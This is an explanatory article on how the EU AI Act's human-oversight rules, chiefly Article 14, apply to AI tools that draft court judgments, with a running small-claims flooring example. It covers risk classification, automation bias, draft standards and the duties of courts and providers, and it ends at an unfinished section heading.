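# Human Review as a Design Requirement for High-Stakes AI: The EU AI Act and Legal AI

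## What does it mean to require human review of an AI system?

Human review of an AI system means that a person checks what the system has produced, before or after someone relies on it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires companies that build what it calls high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems can include software that scores exams and software that drafts court judgments.

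Suppose a customer sues a builder in a small-claims court for €1,800 over a badly laid floor. The builder files a short defence, and an AI tool turns the case data into a draft judgment with reasons and an order to pay. A judge opens the draft and signs it. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples for people who have to apply the Act, describes a very similar tool that generates draft decisions in small claims from structured case data and legal templates. The Commission classes it as high-risk because it works so close to the decision itself. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reported that judges in California were testing a related tool, an AI judicial assistant, and that people would not know whether it was examining their case.

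The judge's signature makes the judgment hers and gives it full legal force, but it is much weaker evidence of what she did before signing. The builder receives the same document whether she went through the file and reached the same result on her own, or read only the draft, found it well written and moved on to the next of forty.

A lawmaker who wants the first kind of signature can tell judges how to work or tell the tool's makers what to build. The AI Act does some of both, but it relies mainly on requirements for the makers.

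### A product-safety law

The Act follows the pattern of EU law on products such as medical devices. A manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and public authorities can later inspect it and have it taken off the market. The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, use the same terms. "Conformity assessment" is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements, and the "CE marking" is the provider's sign that it does. The provider of a judgment-drafting tool makes this assessment itself. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside certifying body, according to the text of the 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026).

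How much a provider must do depends on the risk. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine, social scoring among them.
- **High risk.** The provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight before the system reaches the market.
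- **Transparency risk.** People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, for example, or looking at a deep fake.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act imposes no requirements. When the Commission prepared its proposal, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would be in this group.

A system can become high-risk either through a product that safety law already regulates, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts, along with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It covers the small-claims tool but, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, not a tool for a party's own lawyer. An exemption known as the filter excludes some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory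 tasks.

The Act classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider has in mind, as judged from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This matters for legal software because a general writing assistant and a judgment drafter may run on the same underlying model, but the provider's descriptions can put one under the strictest rules in the Act and leave the other nearly free of them.

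Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. In the example, a software company is the provider and the court is the deployer. If a justice ministry commissioned its own tool and rolled it out under its own name, the ministry would be the provider. The court has given the judge, who is neither provider nor deployer, the job of oversight, and the Act's design duties exist so that she can do it.

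### Oversight, review and automation bias

The Act uses the term *human oversight*, which means that people monitor a system in use and can interpret, reject, correct or stop it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, says it means a person can intervene or overrule an algorithm's decision, or adjust its risk settings. *Human review* is the part of oversight in which a person checks one particular output. A court could be good at review and bad at the rest of oversight, or the reverse. A judge reviews a draft by comparing what the draft says about the floor with the evidence. A court administrator exercises oversight more broadly by noticing that drafts have favoured landlords ever since the last software update and switching the tool off.

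The Act mainly requires that human review be possible. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse an output. It contains no general rule that someone must check every output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control, but no comparable requirement applies to draft judgments.

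Review can also happen at different stages. Before the court adopts the tool, testers can run it on old cases and compare its drafts with the actual judgments. While the tool is in use, the judge can check each draft before signing. After a judgment is issued, an appeal court may correct it, or a second judge may review it as part of a sample of signed judgments. Testing helps estimate how often the tool makes mistakes, but it can't check the draft in the flooring case, which doesn't exist yet. Only the judge's check can catch an error in that draft before the judgment affects the builder's finances. An appeal depends on the losing side noticing the mistake and deciding that €1,800 is worth the trouble. Article 14 covers the period when the system is in use, so it applies to the judge's check and probably to the later sampling. Other parts of the Act cover testing before release.

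Any human check is subject to *automation bias*, which Article 14 describes as a possible "tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. A judge who accepts thirty sound drafts in a row has made no mistake. But if the thirty-first draft misstates the limitation period and she accepts it just as readily, she is over-relying on the tool, because her confidence now comes from its record or its polished prose rather than from anything she has checked in the draft.

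*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines what happens when lawmakers write automation bias, a concept from outside the law, into a statute. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that focusing on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that authorities will find an awareness requirement hard to enforce. The small-claims court illustrates the point about context, because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the court decides whether the judge has forty drafts to get through that day. Walter objects more broadly that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is looking at it.

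### How legal research and drafting tools work

Most current tools of this kind are built around a large language model. Engineers train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it produces an answer by repeating that prediction. Since the training text includes statutes, judgments and legal commentary, the model acquires considerable legal knowledge and a fluent legal style, but it has no register of real cases to check its output against. Citations have a regular form (parties, court, year, number), and a model can generate a citation in that form for a case that does not exist.

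Developers therefore add retrieval. Suppose the judge asks about defective flooring. A search component searches a database of statutes and judgments, by keyword or similarity of meaning, and selects perhaps ten passages. The software adds those passages to the model's input along with the question. The model then generates an answer that draws on them and cites a source for each point, and the judge can click through to a real document.

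This helps a reviewer a lot, but errors can still enter at either stage. The search may miss the leading case or return a judgment that a higher court has since overruled. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may write a sentence that goes beyond what the passage supports. People in the field use *hallucination* for output that is false or that its cited source does not support, so the term covers both invented cases and real cases cited for something the court never decided. An invented case is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

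A drafting tool works in much the same way. It takes the claim form, the defence and the evidence, often with a template for that type of judgment, and generates the document section by section.

Newer tools also work as *agents*, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. The European Commission describes an agent as something that receives input from its environment and acts on that input, for instance by calling other software. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them. In the flooring case, an agent might extract the facts, search for precedents, refine the search after the first results, draft the judgment, check its own citations and place the file in the judge's queue.

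The Commission's list of court tools includes a chain of steps for repetitive cases. The system extracts and groups the facts of the claims, searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of reasoning, and then prepares blocks of text for the final decision. Chaining these steps makes review harder because an early error can carry through to a coherent draft. If the first step takes the wrong delivery date from the file, every later step will be consistent with that date, and a judge who checks only the citations will find them in order. To catch the error, she has to go back to the file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save her.

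### When the rules begin to apply

No court tool has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), delayed them by sixteen months. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from Article 111 of the Act.

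| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III systems, including court tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

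The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the authoritative text of the Omnibus in the Official Journal, dates the Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. The Parliament's record of its vote, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also gives 16 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service, instead dates the adoption to 29 May. The Omnibus was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline.

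The legislators postponed the dates because harmonised standards were late and member states were slow to set up the national authorities that will supervise the rules. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a system that follows one is presumed to comply with the law once the standard is cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extension to August 2025. The first standard, published in October 2026, concerns quality management, and the rest are still in development. A provider designing for human oversight today has no harmonised standard to work from.

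The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with a latest possible date. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so if the standards are delayed again, the deadline will remain the same unless legislators change it again.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description fits human oversight, since the Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment to Article 14. But the Omnibus did weaken a duty in Article 4 that is relevant to reviewers. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they only have to take measures to support the development of that understanding.

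Courts that already use a tool, or buy one soon, may have until after the 2027 date to comply. Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules apply, until its design changes significantly. The recitals extend this exemption to every unit of the same type and model, so if one court starts using a tool in November 2027, another could adopt the identical tool in 2029 and also be exempt. For systems intended for public authorities, which should include courts, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 31 December 2030, but the Act reserves that date for certain large EU databases and IT systems. A private arbitration service has no such end date and could, at least on paper, use an unchanged tool indefinitely.

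The practical value of this is hard to predict. Developers of legal AI often replace the underlying language model, and a provider that has done so may struggle to argue that the design is unchanged.

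## What does Article 14 require a system to be built to do?

Article 14 begins with a required result rather than a list of features. Its first paragraph requires a system to be designed so that human oversight is effective for as long as the system is in use. In the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, this duty expressly includes the interface. An override button makes oversight possible, but it is hard to call that oversight effective if the judge can't tell which drafts need overriding.

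The second paragraph gives the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In a small-claims court, the right at stake is mainly the right to a fair trial. Oversight matters particularly where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't sell a tool that often invents cases and rely on judges to catch them. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. If the manual describes a tool that prepares drafts for a judge to examine, signing them unread is plausibly foreseeable misuse.

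### How much oversight, and who supplies it

Oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A tool that suggests headings for a judgment needs little oversight, one that writes orders to pay needs more, and one that writes orders evicting families needs more still. Autonomy also matters because it affects how much of the process the judge sees. She sees each step when a tool drafts one passage at a time at her request, but only the result when an agent extracts the facts, picks the precedents and puts a finished judgment in her queue. In that case, the provider has to give her some way to review the steps. Context would include the forty drafts a day, at least where the provider should expect courts to use the tool that way.

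Paragraph 3 requires providers to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might be a lock that keeps a draft out of the signing queue until the judge has opened the exhibits it relies on. A measure for the deployer might be a limit on how many drafts the court gives one judge in a day. Either way, the provider has to identify the measure before the system reaches the market, so it can't leave the court to work out oversight for itself.

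Article 9, on risk management, comes close to ranking built-in measures above the others, although Article 14(3) does not. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, to control the risks they can't eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Together, the two provisions leave a provider little room to substitute a warning in the manual for a feature it could have built.

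Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers "as appropriate and proportionate". This lets a provider adjust the strength of each ability to the system. A tool that drafts judgments, for example, doesn't need an emergency stop like an insulin pump's, because nobody is harmed while a draft sits unfinished. It is less clear whether a provider may omit an ability altogether. The phrase could be read that way, but paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without that qualifier. Laux and Ruschemeier see a deeper difficulty. Proportionality comes from fundamental-rights law, which aims to protect individual rights as fully as possible, whereas product-safety law assumes that people can measure harm and compare it with a baseline of acceptable risk. Article 14 leaves the provider to apply both approaches.

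### The five abilities in a judgment-drafting tool

The Act names no features for court software, so a provider has to derive them from general words.

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including by detecting anomalies and unexpected performance. When the judge opens the flooring draft, she needs to know how the tool performed in tests on building disputes, and whether this case has a feature, such as a counterclaim, that the tests didn't cover. A notice on the draft would serve her better than a figure on page 60 of a manual. The court administrator needs information that no single draft can provide, such as how often judges change the proposed outcome, by type of case and software version. With those figures, he could notice if drafts began to favour landlords after an update.

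Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The word "remain" suggests that a single training session is not enough. The point applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, such as the drafting tool. The tool could mark every sentence for which it found no source, or occasionally ask the judge to record what she checked. But point (b) requires only awareness, and a judge who is aware of automation bias could still sign every draft without checking it.

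Under point (c), the judge must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. For a draft judgment, this mostly means being able to trace statements to their sources. Each finding of fact should link to the page of the file it came from, and each statement of law to the relevant paragraph of the statute or decision. The layout should also distinguish the court's standard template from sentences the model generated for the case. A generated summary of the tool's "reasoning" would help less because, like the draft, it can be fluent but wrong.

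Point (d) covers several decisions that are easy to run together:

- **Not using the tool.** The court's case-management system must accept a judgment that the judge has written from a blank page. If the only route to the registry runs through the drafting tool, she has this option on paper only.
- **Disregarding the output.** She can set the draft aside and reach her own result.
- **Overriding it.** She can replace part of the draft, say the sum awarded. The tool should then recalculate the interest and flag any reasons that supported the old sum.
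- **Reversing it.** She can undo an output that has already had some effect.

Reversal is difficult in court because procedural law usually lets only an appeal court change a judgment once it has been issued, apart from a narrow power to correct slips. Software can't change that, but a provider can build in a delay between signature and dispatch so that the judge can withdraw the judgment before it is sent.

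Point (e) requires a way to intervene in the system's operation or to stop it in a safe state. If a tool works in steps, the judge could interrupt it after the first, correct the delivery date and rerun the later steps. A safe state here would mean that no half-finished draft is waiting for a signature and that the case is back on the ordinary list with its deadlines unchanged.

Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover courts, even if a national procedural code puts three judges on a case. This suggests that the legislators could have required an actual check for other systems but chose to do so only for biometrics.

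### Risk management, accuracy, instructions and logs

Four other duties on the provider determine the resources available to an overseer. Article 9 requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and evaluate known and reasonably foreseeable risks, adopt measures to address them, test the system, and ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider of the small-claims tool, for example, would have to record the risk that the judge signs a draft with the wrong limitation period and name the measure meant to prevent it.

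Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no numerical threshold. The choice of metric is also debatable, because the share of drafts that reach the same outcome as the real judgment is a poor guide to how many of the citations are false.

A provider's metric doesn't bind the overseer either. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which the provider treats selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and the tool picks three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, which is unfair by this metric, but picking one more woman would have met the threshold, and the employer may still judge the process fair. They argue that the person overseeing the tool must apply EU non-discrimination law,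 which has relied more on context than on statistics. Similarly, a judge has to decide whether the draft in front of her is right, however accurate the tool is on average.

Under Article 13, the court receives this information in the instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its declared accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, and the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting its output.

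Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that the provider and deployer can monitor it and identify risky situations. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the log must contain at a minimum, including the identity of the people who verified each match. It has no such list for court tools, so a log that shows when the tool produced a draft, but not what the judge did with it, might well comply.

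### A draft standard and a Spanish guide

Providers who want more concrete guidance can turn to two non-binding documents. One is prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight. The public contents list for the German standards institute's edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows the draft's structure but not its requirements.

The draft starts from risk scenarios. One heading is "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to act before harm occurs. For the flooring judgment, this would be the time before the court issues it, which the court largely controls. Another heading covers situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A third, "overload and conflict", might apply to the judge with forty drafts, although Article 14 itself never mentions workload.

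The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Checking a finished draft or sampling signed judgments would presumably count as retrospective review. An alert-triggered measure might hold back a draft that cites a case missing from the database. Continuous monitoring suits machinery better than written text, although an administrator who tracks outcomes each week does something close to it.

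The draft sets separate functional requirements for disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition", so a single "reject" button is unlikely to satisfy all four. It also has a clause on the conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and another on "limitations on residual risk", which together suggest some limit on how much risk a provider may pass on to a court. Other clauses deal with automation bias, including a test for it, and with training material. For biometric systems, the draft covers technical means of blocking unreviewed identifications. A provider of court software could voluntarily adopt a similar safeguard, but the standard is not specific to any sector and has no section on courts.

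DIN published the draft oversight standard on 7 August 2026, and the German public enquiry ran until 7 October. It is still a draft and gives no presumption of conformity, unlike the quality-management standard, EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that EN 18286 had been cited in the Official Journal. The drafters have narrowed the oversight standard since March 2026, when the Serbian standards institute (ISS)'s *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still listed it as also covering transparency. Logging has its own draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). That draft and the one on risk management went out for enquiry in May.

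The procedure for adopting the standards may matter as much as their text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track for AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote and address the enquiry comments in the next version. For example, if a national body objected in September that the overload clause was too weak, providers could be building to that clause until a second edition appears. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency about how the standards bodies do this work.

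The other document is a guide to Article 14 that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), wrote as part of a pilot sandbox, in which companies try out the rules with support from the authorities. One of the guide's two running examples, a system for granting social aid, is fairly close to a court tool. The system proposes an amount for each family, and an official has to validate it.

AESIA distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who can only reverse it afterwards. It recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. A judge would then have to approve every draft before it becomes a judgment, which goes beyond the wording of Article 14. The draft standard's contents list doesn't favour any of its categories in this way.

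Some of the guide's suggestions would transfer easily. To counter automation bias, AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes during testing and training, never in live cases, to see whether staff notice. To help people interpret outputs, it recommends counterfactuals. In the flooring case, one might be a note that the claim would have failed if the customer had sued a year later. AESIA also recommends logging both the action the system proposed and the action the person finally took. Article 12 doesn't clearly require this for court tools, but it may be the most useful item in the guide, because without it nobody can work out later how often judges changed a draft.

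The guide is weaker on paragraph 3. In its summary, the provider supplies measures and the deployer implements them, which leaves out measures that the provider builds in and the deployer can't omit. AESIA also lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy, so a court with a backlog might choose a higher one.

### What the court has to do

Once the high-risk rules apply, the court will have duties of its own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. The court must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A judge can reject a draft, but a clerk who checks drafts before they reach her may not have that authority. The Act doesn't define "support", and it is unclear whether it includes time.

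The court must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and stop using the system. Drafts that favour landlords could present such a risk. As a public authority, the court may not use a system that is not in the EU database of high-risk systems.

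It must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a court, because an appeal can easily take longer and the log might be the only evidence of how a disputed paragraph got into the judgment.

A deployer whose Annex III system makes or assists decisions about natural persons must also tell those people that the system is being used. The Californian trial would not meet this rule because people would not know whether the assistant was examining their case. The duty covers only natural persons, so the customer in the flooring case would receive the notice, but the builder might not if he trades through a company.

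Article 27 also requires bodies governed by public law to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The court must describe how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and how it would respond, and how it will implement human oversight according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions assume an hour of review per draft and the court's schedule allows ten minutes, the court should notice the conflict at this stage.

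Article 26 requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system have the necessary competence and training, and the weakened training duty in Article 4 doesn't displace that requirement. Under the amended Article 4, as quoted in *AI literacy* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, providers and deployers have a general duty to support AI literacy but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union explains in a recital to the amending regulation that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller firms in particular. The change has more effect on tools outside the high-risk category, where Article 26 doesn't apply.

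### Explanations and fines

A person who loses a case may have a right to an explanation under Article 86. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Judgments normally contain reasons already, so the new information would be the tool's role. To explain that role accurately, the court needs to know whether the judge adopted the tool's draft or rewrote it, and that knowledge again depends on what the log records.

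The maximum fine for breaching most provider and deployer duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide based on the consolidated text. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. This maximum covers a provider that breaches Article 14 and a deployer that breaches Article 26. A court may never be fined, because Article 99 lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. Article 74 also bars market surveillance from affecting judges' independence or interfering with their judicial work. The threat of a fine therefore falls mainly on the software company, even for failures that begin with the court's rota.

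### Can a provider make a judge aware?

Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the Act's focus on providers because automation bias arises among the deployer's staff. Psychologists link the bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability, workload, task complexity, the social environment and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but few of the other factors.

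Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to post a notice. They think a notice would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a provider can't claim to have achieved that if it never checks whether its warnings work. Enforcing this would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad signature proves little because a bias normally shows only across many decisions. Re-running the court's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could study the information given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions. Forty signatures at ninety-second intervals would be telling evidence, but it would be available only if the system logs signatures.

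They also raise a problem specific to courts. To show that bias distorted a decision, someone has to know what the unbiased decision would have been, and in law the only way to test the outcome of one procedure is to use another procedure. This seems right for a close case about whether a floor is defective. It is less persuasive for many of a drafting tool's errors, because a reviewer can check a delivery date against the file and look up whether a cited judgment exists.

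Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier found almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why. People can also make the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is demonstrably more accurate. A provider worried about point (b) might make its tool cast doubt on sound drafts, and the judge's needless corrections would then harm the parties. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases and binding deployers as well as providers. The draft standard's heading, "Automation bias and human factors", is at least broader than the Act's wording.

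Articles 9 and 26 answer much of the complaint about the division of duties. Article 9 requires a provider choosing its risk measures to consider the experience and training it can expect of the deployer and the context in which it presumes people will use the system. A company that sells to small-claims courts knows that judges there have long case lists, so it already has to design for their workload. Article 26 then obliges the court to follow the instructions and support its reviewers. If the provider's tests show that judges miss more errors after fifteen drafts, it can set a limit of fifteen in the instructions, and a court that ignores the limit breaks the law. Laux and Ruschemeier accept part of this, finding it plausible that Article 26, read with Article 14, obliges deployers to enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes.

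But the answer depends largely on what the provider writes. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which a court president could cite to oppose a daily limit on drafts. However, the wording lets a deployer choose how to carry out the provider's measures, not whether to do so. Neither article specifies how many drafts a judge can properly check in a day, and a company that markets its tool for clearing backlogs has little reason to put a low number in the manual.

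## Which legal AI tools does the requirement cover?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider has to design a judge's drafting tool for her review only if the tool is high-risk. For software that helps resolve disputes, this depends mainly on point 8(a) of Annex III, which concerns tools intended for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf, and similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

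Recital 61 explains that AI in this area is listed in point 8(a) because it may significantly affect democracy, the rule of law and the rights to an effective remedy and a fair trial. AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals impose no duties themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 61 also narrows point 8(a) by excluding purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, and by including alternative dispute resolution only where the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

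The most detailed interpretation of these provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote the draft partly for market surveillance authorities, so a provider that departs from it will probably have to explain why.

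### The elements of point 8(a)

The Act doesn't define "judicial authority". The European Commission takes the term to mean mainly courts and judges, and other bodies that exercise judicial functions. The Commission excludes bodies that run the court system without deciding cases, notaries, and regulators such as competition authorities. Prosecutors normally fall under Annex III's separate point on law enforcement, but they may also be judicial authorities where national law makes them sufficiently independent. Who buys the tool shouldn't matter, because a drafting tool that a justice ministry buys for judges is still intended for a judicial authority.

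A person acts "on behalf of" a court when the court has delegated or commissioned the work. Suppose the judge in the flooring case appoints an expert to inspect the floor, and the expert uses an AI system to analyse the exhibits and write the report. The Commission says such an expert may be acting on the court's behalf, because the task falls within the court's mandate and under its procedural control. An expert hired by the builder is not, even if both experts use the same kind of software.

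Under this test, a lawyer can count as acting on a court's behalf. In its response to the Commission's earlier consultation, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE, 2025) considered a lawyer whom a court appoints as trustee of a bankrupt company. She uses AI to prepare a recommendation on disqualifying the company's former managers. The CCBE thinks she does not act on the court's behalf, but it acknowledges that it could not establish the legal position in all 27 member states. The Commission's later test seems to leave more room to conclude that she does.

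Point 8(a) refers to researching and interpreting facts and law "and" applying the law to the facts, which suggests that a tool must do both to be covered. The Commission reads the "and" as "or". Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary for arbitration lawyers, notes that this considerably broadens the requirement. Under this reading, a tool that interprets a limitation statute for a judge is high-risk even if she applies the statute to the facts herself and the tool doesn't recommend an outcome.

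Retrieving legal information does not by itself bring a tool under the requirement. The European Commission distinguishes finding legal sources from interpreting them, for example by resolving an ambiguity, drawing a conclusion from several judgments or suggesting precedents that fit the facts.

A tool used in alternative dispute resolution is high-risk if the outcome has legal effect, which depends on national law. Arbitration normally qualifies because an award binds the parties. Mediation usually does not, because it ends in a voluntary agreement, although the parties can sometimes make that agreement enforceable. The outcome only has to bind one side, so a tool that drafts decisions for a consumer complaints board is high-risk if those decisions bind the business but not the consumer. The 2025 amendments to the EU directive on consumer disputes also give parties the right to know that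 a body uses automated means to reach its decision, and to request a human review of the outcome. Article 14 does not give these rights to the parties in a court case.

Wolters Kluwer objects to the Commission listing arbitral institutions among the bodies concerned. An institution administers the case while the arbitrators decide it, so the duties could apply to the wrong organisation.

### How the Commission sorts court tools

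The European Commission gives examples of tools that are high-risk, tools that fall outside point 8(a), and tools that fall within it but are exempt under the filter. The table shows some of these examples, all for use by courts.

| What the tool does | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or part of one | High-risk | Interprets facts and law and applies the law |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk | Helps with the core judicial task |
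| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk | Makes a substantive assessment |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Outside | Works as a search engine |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside | Records without analysing |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside | Organises without evaluating |
| Anonymises judgments | Outside | Ancillary administration |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | Narrow procedural or preparatory task |
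| Searches a case-law database in natural language and summarises results | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Improves the style of a judge's finished draft | Exempt | Improves completed human work |
| Checks a finished draft against the file for gaps | Exempt | Improves completed human work |

Article 14 does not apply to tools outside point 8(a) or to tools exempt under the filter, but a provider that uses the filter must document its reasoning before the tool reaches the market. Under the draft guidelines, which predate the Omnibus, it must also register the tool in the EU database. Authorities can later review the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid the rules.

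Article 6(3) sets four conditions for the filter, and a tool needs to meet only one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
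- It performs a preparatory task, which the European Commission takes to mean supplying general input rather than evaluating the case.

A list of the statutes on defective building work would be preparatory, but a note that the builder is probably liable would not. The Commission wants the conditions for exemption read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. No tool that profiles people can be exempt, so a claim-sorting tool would lose its exemption if it also scored claimants for reliability.

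Whether a tool is high-risk can depend on whether it drafts the judgment or checks it afterwards. A tool is exempt if it only points out that the judge hasn't dealt with the delivery date in the flooring judgment she has written. It would lose the exemption if it also suggested what the date was. A tool that writes the judgment for her to check against the file is high-risk.

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to defend. It puts the chronology tool outside point 8(a) because the tool organises evidence without drawing conclusions. But if the invoice and the customer's email give different delivery dates, the tool must either show both or choose one. If it chooses one, it has interpreted the facts, and its choice could determine whether the customer sued in time.

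Search raises a similar difficulty. The natural-language database is exempt, while a tool that selects precedents by analysing the facts is high-risk. Yet the judge could type the facts of the flooring dispute into the database and get much the same list of cases. The provider's description might settle the product's legal status, but she would be no less likely to trust the list.

The CCBE would be stricter about court research and considers an AI system that finds case law and legal literature for a judge to be high-risk, because it could lead to rubber-stamping and miscarriages of justice. It is particularly concerned that a court could find its own sources and rule on them without disclosing them to the parties, who would then have no chance to respond. This is a good reason to worry about search tools, even if the Commission's reading fits the words of point 8(a) better. CADE's *CDT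 Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe also warned that several examples in the draft could lead to inconsistent application of the Act.

### Does adding a human reviewer change the classification?

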